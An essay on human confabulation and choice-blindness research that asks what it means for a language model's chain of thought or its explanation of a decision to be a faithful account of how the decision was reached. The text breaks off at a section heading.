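# Human confabulation and the demand that AI systems explain how they decide

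## What does it mean to be wrong about one's own reasons?

People confabulate when they sincerely give an account that is false or has no grounds. Doctors first used the word for patients with damaged memories. Psychologists and philosophers now apply it to healthy people too, because experiments since the 1970s suggest that people explaining their own choices often give reasons that had little to do with those choices. This matters in practice now that AI systems recommend medical treatments and loans, and many people want those systems to explain how they reach their decisions. If human experts cannot meet that demand either, it is fair to ask whether anyone should make it of a machine.

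Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a heart attack nine days after her eightieth birthday. The hospital has to decide whether to perform a bypass operation, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. Her doctor and an AI system working from the same file both recommend against it. When asked why, both answer that her kidneys are weak and the recovery would be long and risky.

### Justification and process account

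Someone who asks "why?" about a recommendation may want to know whether it is a good one, or how the doctor or the system reached it. A justification answers the first question by giving reasons that support the decision, whether or not they produced it. Anyone with the patient's file and some medical knowledge can check those reasons. A process account answers the second question by stating which factors influenced the decision and by what steps. The file is little help in checking this kind of account. It shows that the patient's kidneys are weak, but not whether this led the doctor to advise against operating, which depends on what happened in the doctor's head. A process account is faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision.

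Philosophers of science draw a closely related distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification, which they often associate with Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that the first is the thinking that actually led someone to an idea, and the second is the defence of the idea's correctness. On the usual reading, an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it, and the same would be true of a recommendation against surgery.

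Even if the doctor's justification holds up, a faithful process account is useful, mainly because it helps predict what the doctor will do with the next patient. If the birthday really tipped the decision, the doctor may decide against a man of eighty with healthy kidneys tomorrow, and find some other reason that fits his file. People who oversee AI systems, meaning those who check the systems' decisions and can correct or stop them, have the same interest in a faithful process account, because a sound justification covers only the case in hand.

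There is evidence that a patient's eightieth birthday can affect a surgeon's decision. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared American heart-attack patients admitted to hospital in the two weeks before their eightieth birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of the younger group (308 of 4,426) and 5.3% of the older group (265 of 5,036). Clinical guidelines do not recommend fewer bypasses at that age, and the researchers found no such drop around the birthdays from 77 to 79 or from 81 to 83. They suspect left-digit bias, the tendency to see $5.00 as much more expensive than $4.99, though they could not completely rule out other differences between the groups. The effect may also vary by treatment. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*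 reports that chemotherapy use fell from 50% at age 79 to 45% at age 80, but found no difference in surgery.

We can learn very little about any one doctor from these numbers. About 93 in 100 patients just under eighty went without a bypass, compared with about 95 in 100 just over eighty. Even if the birthday caused the whole difference, and never made a doctor more likely to operate, it would account for only about two in every hundred refusals. Olenski and colleagues also didn't ask the doctors for their reasons. To show that someone has given a false process account, a researcher needs to know both what influenced the person's decision and what the person said about it.

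### Confabulation, lying and ignorance

The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the clinical notion of confabulation to the psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff's work on amnesic patients. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a typical patient, a man of 61 with a memory disorder caused by heavy drinking. He told the staff that he had been in hospital for two days, when he had been there for about ten weeks. He said that he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother was visiting every week. Some of his answers had been true in the past. For example, he said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, when he had done so thirty years earlier.

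The man lacked the memory he needed to answer the question, and something plausible filled the gap, so it would be odd to call his answer a lie. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, extends the idea from memories to reasons. On her account, people confabulate about a choice when they are unaware of some of its key causes but still make a poorly grounded claim about them. They often then form further false beliefs that fit the claim. In her example, a company director's hidden bias leads her to hire Tim over Arya. The director explains that Tim had more relevant experience, and so comes to believe it, although the two CVs show equal experience.

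Unlike a liar, the director does not know that the reason she gives is not the real one. Her case also differs from plain ignorance. A doctor who answers "I honestly can't say, it just felt wrong" has not confabulated, because she is aware that she doesn't know her reasons. A confabulator lacks that awareness, so she never answers "I don't know." People do give that answer about some things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) borrow an earlier writer's example of people who are asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name and can usually say only that it came to them. The same people answer fluently when asked why they like somebody, though Nisbett and Wilson argue that they have little more access to the process in that case.

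Older definitions require a confabulation to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* objects that the same process can produce either a true story or a false one. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that the fault is causal, because what the person seems to remember does not depend in the right way on any earlier record of the event. The same reasoning applies to the explanations people give for their decisions. Suppose a doctor would have cited the patient's kidneys as her reason no matter what had influenced her, and this time the kidneys did influence her. Her account is faithful by luck, and it has no better grounds than it would have had on any other day. This is why the definition at the start reads "false or has no grounds".

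### Good decisions with false accounts, and true accounts without introspection

Bortolotti distinguishes the possibilities using invented shoppers, modelled on a well-known experiment. Three of them choose one pair of stockings from four identical pairs and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so she is mistaken about the stockings but not about why she chose them. Roberto confabulates, because he chose the pair for its position and has no idea that its position mattered. Swati was also influenced by position, but she took "why?" as a request for a good reason, so she meant her answer as a justification, though a poor one, and not as an account of how she chose. A fourth shopper, Freya, chooses a nightgown because of its position but explains her choice by saying that it is softer than the other one, and it is in fact softer.

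The doctor may be in Freya's situation. The kidneys are weak and the operation may well be unwise, but the birthday may still be what tipped the decision. In that case the recommendation and its justification still stand, and only the process account is false. A good record of decisions is therefore poor evidence that the accounts given for them are faithful. Conversely, a doctor who misreads a laboratory report and refuses to operate because of a kidney disease the patient does not have can give a faithful account of a bad decision.

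Swati's case poses a problem for researchers. If people in an experiment understand "why?" as she did, it is unfair to mark their answers as failed process accounts, even when the answers fit the facts badly.

A person can also give a faithful account of her own reasons by inference rather than introspection. Suppose the doctor has read the bypass figures and says, "Her being just past eighty probably influenced me." She may be right, but she inferred this from published research, and a colleague could have said the same about her. Her remark is therefore not introspection, which here means knowledge of one's own mental processes that does not come from inference an outside observer could make equally well.

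Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people correctly report their higher mental processes, it is generally because they have applied an everyday theory about what causes what, and the theory happens to fit. If so, their reports should be accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and inaccurate when it is not. People would be likely to miss the influence of the first digit of a patient's age, for example, because hardly anyone thinks of it as a reason to withhold surgery. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) described the resulting view that introspection gives people the contents of consciousness, such as some of their current thoughts and feelings, but that they have to infer the processes behind those contents.

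*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the sceptics have the wrong target because a decision process is distinct from its psychological causes. The objection has some force in the hospital case. The doctor may have weighed the danger of surgery against the benefit, as she says she did, without knowing that the birthday had already made the danger look larger. Her account is then right about the steps but omits a factor, which is a lesser fault than inventing the weighing. But the missing factor is what matters most to an overseer who wants to predict her next decision.

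### When the decider is a language model

The AI system in the example is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the bypass case, the chain of thought might run to a page and discuss the kidney results and the risks of surgery before giving the recommendation.

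The working reads like an account of a process. Whether it is faithful is a question of fact, because the text is the output of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the working can influence the answer, but the number 80 in the file may have fixed the outcome before the working began. The same question arises when a model explains its answer afterwards, as the doctor did. "Confabulation" is an awkward word for such cases because it presupposes sincerity, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean in a language model. "Faithful" avoids this problem because it concerns only whether the account matches the process.

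A model can be wrong about why its choice worked, which is easy to confuse with being unfaithful about how it made the choice. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested a language model that chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. The model's choices improved results 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. In one run, the program sped up by about 1%. The model attributed this to the processor fetching less data from slow memory, but the relevant measurement hardly changed. In a second task, tuning the training of a neural network, 90% of the explanations matched and 60% of the choices helped. Chacón Sartori puts the error on each score at 10 to 15 points. Because the explanations covered why a setting worked, not how the model picked it,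 the results from these two tasks bear on the model's justifications but don't show whether it was faithful. The counterpart in the hospital would be a doctor who is right to avoid surgery in patients with weak kidneys but wrong about why they do badly.

### How anyone can tell

Nobody can directly observe how the doctor reaches a decision, but researchers can design experiments in which they know something about a decision that the person making it does not.

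Researchers can vary a possible cause at random. For example, they can send several hundred doctors the same patient file, with the age given as 79 in half of the copies and 80 in the rest, and ask for a recommendation and the reasons for it. If clearly fewer doctors recommend surgery for the 80-year-old, the age made the difference, because the copies were assigned at random. If no doctor mentions age, some of them have left out something that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's famous experiment with shoppers and identical stockings used a similar design. Like the bypass figures, this design can show that some people in a group are wrong about their own reasons, but it can't show which ones.

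Experimenters can also leave the causes of a choice alone and change its apparent outcome. For example, a doctor fills in a form recommending against an operation, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for one in favour, then asks her to explain her recommendation. If she defends the operation and describes how she came to favour it, her account cannot be a record of the process that led to that choice, because she never made it. Psychologists have done this with photographs of faces. The swap can identify a false account given by a particular person, which randomly varying the causes cannot. The swap alone does not show how far people explain their real choices in the same way.

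The remaining design needs no trick, only patience. Give one doctor a hundred files that differ in age, kidney function and so on, collect her recommendations, and find the rule that best reproduces them. In the simplest version each patient gets a score

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is a factor, such as age, and each $w$ is the weight that it carries; the doctor favours surgery when the score passes some threshold. The weights that come out of her choices are her fitted weights. The weights that she gives when someone asks how much each factor counted are her stated weights. If she says that age hardly mattered and the fitted weight on age is large, there is a good case that she is wrong about her own rule. The case is not watertight. Older patients tend to have weaker kidneys, so real files make it hard to separate the two factors, and quite different rules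 can sometimes reproduce the same choices about equally well.

If the doctor's stated and fitted weights agree, her account is faithful as far as this method can show, but she may have based it on knowing how doctors in general think. We can test this by asking a colleague with the same files and training to guess her weights. Her account is evidence of introspection only to the extent that it is more accurate than the colleague's guess.

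## What did Nisbett and Wilson find?

The central idea of Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper was to compare a person's account with an outsider's guess. Several cognitive psychologists had already claimed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but never of the thinking itself. That claim rested on research into perception and memory, and nobody had shown that it also held for judgements, choices and problem-solving. Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence on this from other researchers' experiments, some of it unpublished, and added several small studies of their own.

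Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot report accurately what influenced a judgement or choice. When people try, they may rely on everyday theories about causes, which they share with most people around them, rather than on any memory of what went on in their heads. Nisbett and Wilson also concluded that even correct reports come from such theories.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks off, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. He will be right, because the blow is conspicuous and there are few other plausible causes. But Nisbett and Wilson argued that he knows why he dislikes the stranger in much the same way as a bystander would.

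### A swinging cord and a brand of detergent

One of the best experiments in the paper dates from 1931, when the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room was full of objects such as poles, clamps and extension cords. People quickly found easy solutions, such as lengthening one of the cords, and after each one Maier asked for a different way. Most did not think of the hardest solution on their own, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually put a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

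Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning.

A further result makes it doubtful that even that third knew what had helped them. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord in front of people did not help them. Some of his participants saw this useless hint before the useful one, and every one of them said that the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people credited the twirled weight because it seemed more likely to make someone think of tying a weight to a cord. They admit that the evidence comes from a single spatial puzzle, and that spatial reasoning may be hard to put into words. But this difficulty can't be the whole explanation,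 because people who could name one hint had the words to name the other.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some learned the pair "ocean-moon", for example, which the researchers expected to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight target words, learning the relevant pair raised the average share of students who gave the target from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned them when asked why they had given their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

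When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third of the students said they probably had. These answers were also unreliable. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who claimed an influence with an estimate of how many the pair had really influenced. The claims ranged from 0% to 244% of the estimate, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported it than were estimated to have felt it.

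It is hard to call any one of these students wrong. If 10% name Tide without help and 20% name it after learning the pair, about half of the students who named it after learning the pair would have done so anyway. A student in that half who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be right. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, object that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for participants to identify. The word-pair study shows how this can happen, since the researchers could compare people who had learned the pairs with people who had not, while each student had only his own case to go on. This is a good reason to be careful about judging individuals, but it doesn't explain why almost nobody mentioned the pairs even as a possible influence, when the pairs had made the difference for about half of those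 who gave the target word.

### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson came across their most famous result by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's opinions of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right over the one on the far left by "almost four to one". Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. In a study with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people also chose the one on the far right disproportionately often.

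Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the exact shares from Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right. With 52 shoppers, that is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, we would expect about 13 people to choose each pair. Moving 11 people from the left half to the right turns that even split into the actual one. Position therefore need only have changed the choices of about a fifth of the shoppers, and the other 41 may have been right to deny that it affected them.

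Even the 11 may have been right about their reasons. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an objection they credit to Smith and Miller. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that the shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical stockings, she would choose the pair on the far right, but only because she looked at it last. Her rule was about quality, so she would be correct to give quality as her reason. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

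The shoppers may have done this, but Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask them whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. The rule also can't explain every choice, because shoppers who applied it strictly to identical pairs would all have chosen the one on the far right, and only 40% did. The rest must have followed some other rule or thought they noticed differences between the pairs. A shopper who thought the last pair felt finer would, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, be mistaken about the stockings but right about why she chose them.

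*Telling Just What We Know* distinguishes a decision process from its causes, which leads to a similar verdict on the shoppers. It also accuses the sceptics of confusing introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. Nisbett and Wilson had partly allowed for this. They accepted that people might do better if someone interrupted them mid-decision or coached them to attend to their own thinking. They limited their claim to answers given seconds or minutes after the decision, though that is when people usually have to explain themselves.

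Even if the objectors are right about the process, some of the shoppers would have chosen a different pair had the pairs been in a different order, and those who flatly denied that position had any effect were wrong. As with the doctor and the birthday, the factor missing from the explanation matters to anyone who wants to predict the next choice.

It is also unclear how general the position effect is. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found it only when they laid the objects out in a particular way. According to Nakajima and colleagues, another team found it with athletic socks, but only when people were in a hurry. Several studies found a preference for the middle instead. In one, shoppers in Californian supermarkets took 71% of items from the middle two of four rows of identical products. Nakajima and colleagues repeated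 that study in Japan and found a preference for the right, though a much weaker one than with the stockings. With four rows, shoppers took 127 items from the leftmost and 181 from the rightmost. Nakajima and colleagues also estimated that people in a university cafeteria with three bins of chopsticks took about twice as many pairs from the right-hand bin as from the left-hand one.

None of these shoppers or diners had to explain their choices, so the counts can help show whether position matters but not whether people know it does. The reason for the effect also remains open, though Nakajima and colleagues suspect that handedness explains many cases. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima's team put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm so that people would pick goods off a shelf with the other. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost position, and those using the left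 hand took 63% from the leftmost. But picking something up is a different task from judging its quality, so this doesn't settle what happened with the stockings.

Kuehberger and colleagues also found that people could predict the position effect with enough help imagining the situation. This is a problem for Nisbett and Wilson, who thought position seemed too outrageous a cause for people to suspect. Overall, the position experiment is one of their weaker ones, although it is their best known.

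### Factors that did nothing and changes that nobody noticed

According to the objection to the stockings study, position affected the choice through some other reason, which the shopper then reported correctly. This can't explain cases where people credit a factor that had no measurable effect, and Nisbett and Wilson found such cases in several studies. In one, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. On average, removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had made the scene more moving.

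In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. A different group saw the film out of focus. This also had no detectable effect, and most of the group correctly said it had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson called this their only case of reasonably good accuracy.

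These studies have weaknesses too. The experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking students whether the conditions had affected their ratings, so some may have said yes because it seemed the expected answer. Nisbett and Wilson concede that this could have contributed to the answers. The average ratings could also hide effects on individuals, since noise that irritated some people and made others concentrate harder might leave the average unchanged.

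Sometimes people did not even notice that their opinions had changed. Social psychologists have found that people who write an essay against their own opinion tend to move towards the view they argued for, as long as they feel they chose to write it. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell repeated this kind of experiment in 1970, and afterwards asked people what they had thought a week earlier. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. The essay-writers' opinions had changed substantially, but they said they had thought the same all along.

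A 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman examined high school students' opinions on busing, the policy of transporting children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. Groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against them. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that their answers could be checked against the original questionnaires. On average, the former supporters recalled having been against busing.

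Both studies test memory for an old opinion, so a student might have noticed the change at the time and later forgotten it. But none of the students said the discussion had changed their minds. If they were unaware of the change, they could not have given a faithful account of the process behind it.

### Why the observers matter

The experiments so far suggest that people misreport what influenced them, but they provide little evidence about where the reports come from. People might be introspecting inaccurately. To argue that they are not introspecting at all, Nisbett and Wilson needed to compare their reports with those of someone who had no access to their minds.

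Johansson and colleagues (2006) explain the logic in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*. Researchers give a second group of people a general description of the situation and ask them to predict how participants would react. These observers are like the colleague who guesses the doctor's weights. If they give the same account as the participants, there is no sign that the participants have any inside access.

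In the main study of this kind that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Each of four details appeared in some files but not others: that the applicant was physically attractive, that she was academically outstanding, that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some participants that they would meet her. Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how the five factors had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew that she was attractive.

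The table gives the correlations between the groups' average answers. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means one tends to rise as the other falls.

| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports compared with observers' predictions | Participants' reports compared with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
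| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

Participants were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson had expected this, because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. On the other three ratings, participants' reports had little to do with the real effects, and the observers did about as badly.

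The intelligence result doesn't show how participants arrived at their answers, because the two groups would also have agreed if participants had introspected successfully and the observers' theories were correct. The mistakes are more informative, because two people with separate sources of information may well agree when both are right but are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Participants and outsiders made the same mistakes in other studies too. In a series of experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. People who had only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which pairs would work resembled the students' reports,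 and both were slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs that had worked.

Smith and Miller argue that several of the studies by Nisbett and his colleagues used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found what they describe as clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. At the very least, the correlations are weak evidence that participants had no access, because each one compares averages for only five factors. If those five are treated as a sample of all the factors that might matter, the 95% confidence interval for a measured correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91.

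Averages can also hide real self-knowledge. Suppose every participant understated how much the prospect of meeting the applicant had influenced her, but those it influenced most reported a larger effect than the others did. They would know something about themselves that no observer could guess, but the average would show only the understatement. The study could not have detected this, because each participant read only one version of the file, and so nobody could work out how much any factor had influenced her in particular. Newell and Shanks point to later studies in which participants predicted or explained their own responses better than observers could.

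### How much of the theory survives?

A result like that doesn't necessarily refute Nisbett and Wilson, because they accept that people have plenty of private knowledge. A man may know that he hates it when strangers slap him on the back, or that he wasn't paying attention to the music at a party. This knowledge can help him explain his behaviour better than an observer could, without giving him any access to the process that produced it. So if participants and observers do equally well, Nisbett and Wilson can say that both relied on shared beliefs about causes, and if participants do better, they can say that the participants knew some extra facts. Smith and Miller object that this makes the position impossible to falsify, and that Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental processes that people supposedly can't report.

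The complaint about definitions is more serious. Nisbett and Wilson did make a prediction that could fail, that participants would generally be no more accurate than observers. But they accept that the psychology professor in Maier's experiment pictured the monkeys, and that the picture may even have helped him reach the solution. They still deny that he reported the process, because the picture was only an intermediate result. If every step that someone can report counts as a result, nobody could report a process, whatever the experiments showed.

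The studies are better evidence that people's explanations are often wrong than that people have no access to how they decide. Maier's participants credited a useless hint, and most of the students who heard the saw blamed it for ratings that it had not measurably lowered. These errors need explaining whether or not people have some such access. The theory that people draw on shared causal beliefs to explain their decisions accounts for the errors well, but it doesn't follow that they use nothing else.

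The theory also suggests when to distrust an explanation. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become less accurate as time passes, because people forget what was present and fill the gap with something typical. They expected people to overlook the influence of the order in which they judged things and of comparisons with whatever came just before. For example, a doctor might judge a patient fit for surgery partly because the previous patient was much sicker, and never think to mention it. They also thought people look for large causes of large effects. In an earlier study, insomniacs Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked things like an overheated bedroom.

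Wilson and Nisbett (1978) reported four experiments in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior* and concluded that people's explanations may be of little value as a guide to what influenced them. But in their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson say openly that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them. They add that they were bad at this, since many factors they expected to matter did not, and vice versa. That makes it less likely that they rigged the results, but their situations still weren't a fair sample of the decisions people make, so we can't infer from a high error rate in such studies how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life.

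## What is choice blindness?

Almost thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's paper, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden used a conjuring trick to detect when individual people gave false reasons, without needing to know what had influenced their choices. They let people choose between two things, secretly gave them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, a failure the researchers named "choice blindness", and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

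### Two photographs and a sleeve

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test 120 people. In each trial, the experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On swap trials, a card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. The experimenter lowered the photographs to the table and slid the card from behind the chosen photograph across to the participant, covering the photograph itself with his sleeve. About two seconds after the faces went out of view, the participant picked up a picture of the woman they had rejected, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen her.

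Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. The experimenter asked for reasons after every swap and after three ordinary choices. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The analysis covered 354 swaps, after excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick.

The participants caught 46 of these swaps, or 13%, on the spot. The researchers counted any sign that a participant had noticed something wrong, even if the person couldn't say what. Afterwards they interviewed everyone, starting with "What did you think about the experiment?" and asking steadily more specific questions. Finally, they explained the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Anyone who said yes could look through the pictures and pick out the swapped ones. In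 total, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting correct picks by people who also picked out unswapped pictures.

The detection rate depends on how detections are counted. If the interview had ended after the opening question about anything odd, it would have added only one detection. People who catch one swap also start to watch for others, so the researchers calculated a second rate that left out everything after a person's first detection, and it was significantly lower.

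Participants with five seconds did no better than those with two. Those with unlimited time noticed more, but even with the less similar pairs of faces, they caught at most 27% of the swaps on the spot. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no measurable difference. Inattention to the pictures doesn't seem to explain the missed swaps either. In an earlier computer version with 18 people, eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing, but they caught only 37% of the swaps.

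The researchers also asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would notice if someone switched the faces in an experiment like this one. Of these, 84% said they would.

### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

Some of the reasons fitted only the face the participant was given. Johansson and colleagues describe someone who chose a blonde woman, received a picture of a dark-haired one, and said he had chosen her because she had dark hair. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), mentions a reason based on earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. Such explanations can't be faithful, because the woman the participant chose didn't have the feature.

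Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when a participant said "because she smiled" about a woman with a solemn expression. Participants who gave such reasons had missed the swap but still seemed to remember something about the face they preferred. Many more reasons could apply to either woman because they cited things everyone has, such as a nose or a personality.

Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found explanations from swapped and ordinary trials equally confident, detailed and emotional. The Lund researchers had expected huge differences. We would expect the two kinds of explanation to sound different if people remember their reasons on ordinary trials and have to make them up on swapped ones. People questioned their own motives a little more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

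To look for differences that the raters might have missed, Johansson et al. collected new explanations from 80 people, who caught 27.5% of the swaps. That left 228 explanations of ordinary choices and 163 of choices the person had not made. Some were short, averaging 20 words. For the others, the experimenter nodded and prompted the participant to keep talking for up to a minute. They then compared more than 30 features of the wording, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, the length and variety of words, and the pronouns that help computers detect lies.

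They found two differences, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about ordinary choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With that many comparisons, a few differences of this size are likely to appear by chance. Neither difference remained significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The method was able to detect some differences, since the same word counts showed more than twenty between men and women.

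The 2005 paper raises what it calls a radical reading of such results, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting "needs to be argued for". But similar wording is weak evidence that ordinary explanations are confabulated, because explanations with very different origins can sound alike. Johansson et al. note that untrained people do no better than chance at telling lies from truths by their wording, and that carefully tuned software is right only 60 to 65% of the time.

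### Jam, pensions and moral opinions

In a commentary on the 2006 analysis, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which of two strangers is prettier. They suggested that people might give up such a choice easily, and that a test using moral decisions would be more convincing.

The Lund group had already tried the trick in a supermarket. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas and say which of each they preferred. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam or tea in each half. For either the jams or the teas, the experimenter turned the jars upside down while closing them, so a shopper who went back to sample her favourite again got the other one.

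The shoppers caught 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps, but they noticed fewer than half of these at the time. In about 12% of swaps, the shopper said the sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter than before, without realising it was a different product. The researchers counted this as detection too. Shoppers caught fewer than half of the swaps even when the choice was between spicy cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, or between tea that smelled of mango and tea that smelled of liquorice.

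In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) tested a more serious but still hypothetical choice. They asked people in Ireland to build pension portfolios from three to six funds, using brochures modelled on real ones. A few seconds after a participant handed in her selection, it appeared on a screen with one fund changed, and the experimenter asked her to explain each choice. Each participant faced up to two swaps, the first for a similar fund and the second for one that was much riskier or much safer.

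Of the 98 participants whose results McLaughlin and Somerville analysed, 24.5% caught the first swap, which ended the experiment for them. Of the rest, 33.8% caught the second. McLaughlin and Somerville put the overall detection rate per swap between 28.5% and 37.2%, depending on whether they assumed that people who caught the first swap would also have caught the second. But about half of the participants caught a swap, so headline figures for choice blindness can make people seem more oblivious than they are.

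Hall, Johansson and Strandberg extended the swaps to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They used a paper survey that secretly reversed some of people's answers, on both general moral principles and issues then in the news, to see whether people would argue for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. They again reported choice blindness. In a 2013 study, the group used the method on political attitudes and voting intentions. Other researchers have tried swaps with objects chosen by touch and with reports of psychiatric symptoms. By 2026, researchers had also tried them with language models and with people who rate AI systems' answers.

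A swap may also affect what people later think they prefer. In a computer version of the experiment, Johansson gave people a surprise memory test after they had finished choosing. They saw all the pairs again, with no time limit, and had to say which item they had preferred. For swapped pairs, they tended to pick the item that had been falsely presented as their choice. This alone doesn't establish a change in taste, because people might just remember which picture they had last seen presented as their choice. A change in later choices is stronger evidence, and Hall and colleagues mention a further experiment in which people chose repeatedly and the swaps substantially changed their preferences.

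### When people catch more swaps

In the experiments with faces, the similarity of the options made no measurable difference to how often people noticed a swap. But shoppers caught significantly more swaps between the least similar jams and teas than between the most similar ones. They also caught more jam swaps when they had rated the two jams further apart, though this didn't hold for tea.

Participants building pension portfolios were about 4 percentage points more likely to catch a swap for each extra minute they spent on the task, and about 8 points more likely for each extra correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge. They were about 6 points less likely to catch one for each extra fund in the portfolio. People who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to catch a swap, which seems to conflict with the idea that familiarity helps people notice swaps. McLaughlin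 and Somerville suggest that they may have been less interested in the task.

Half of the pension participants had read a warning that employers might change employees' choices without consent. The warning described almost exactly what was about to happen to them, but it made no significant difference.

### Did people notice and keep quiet?

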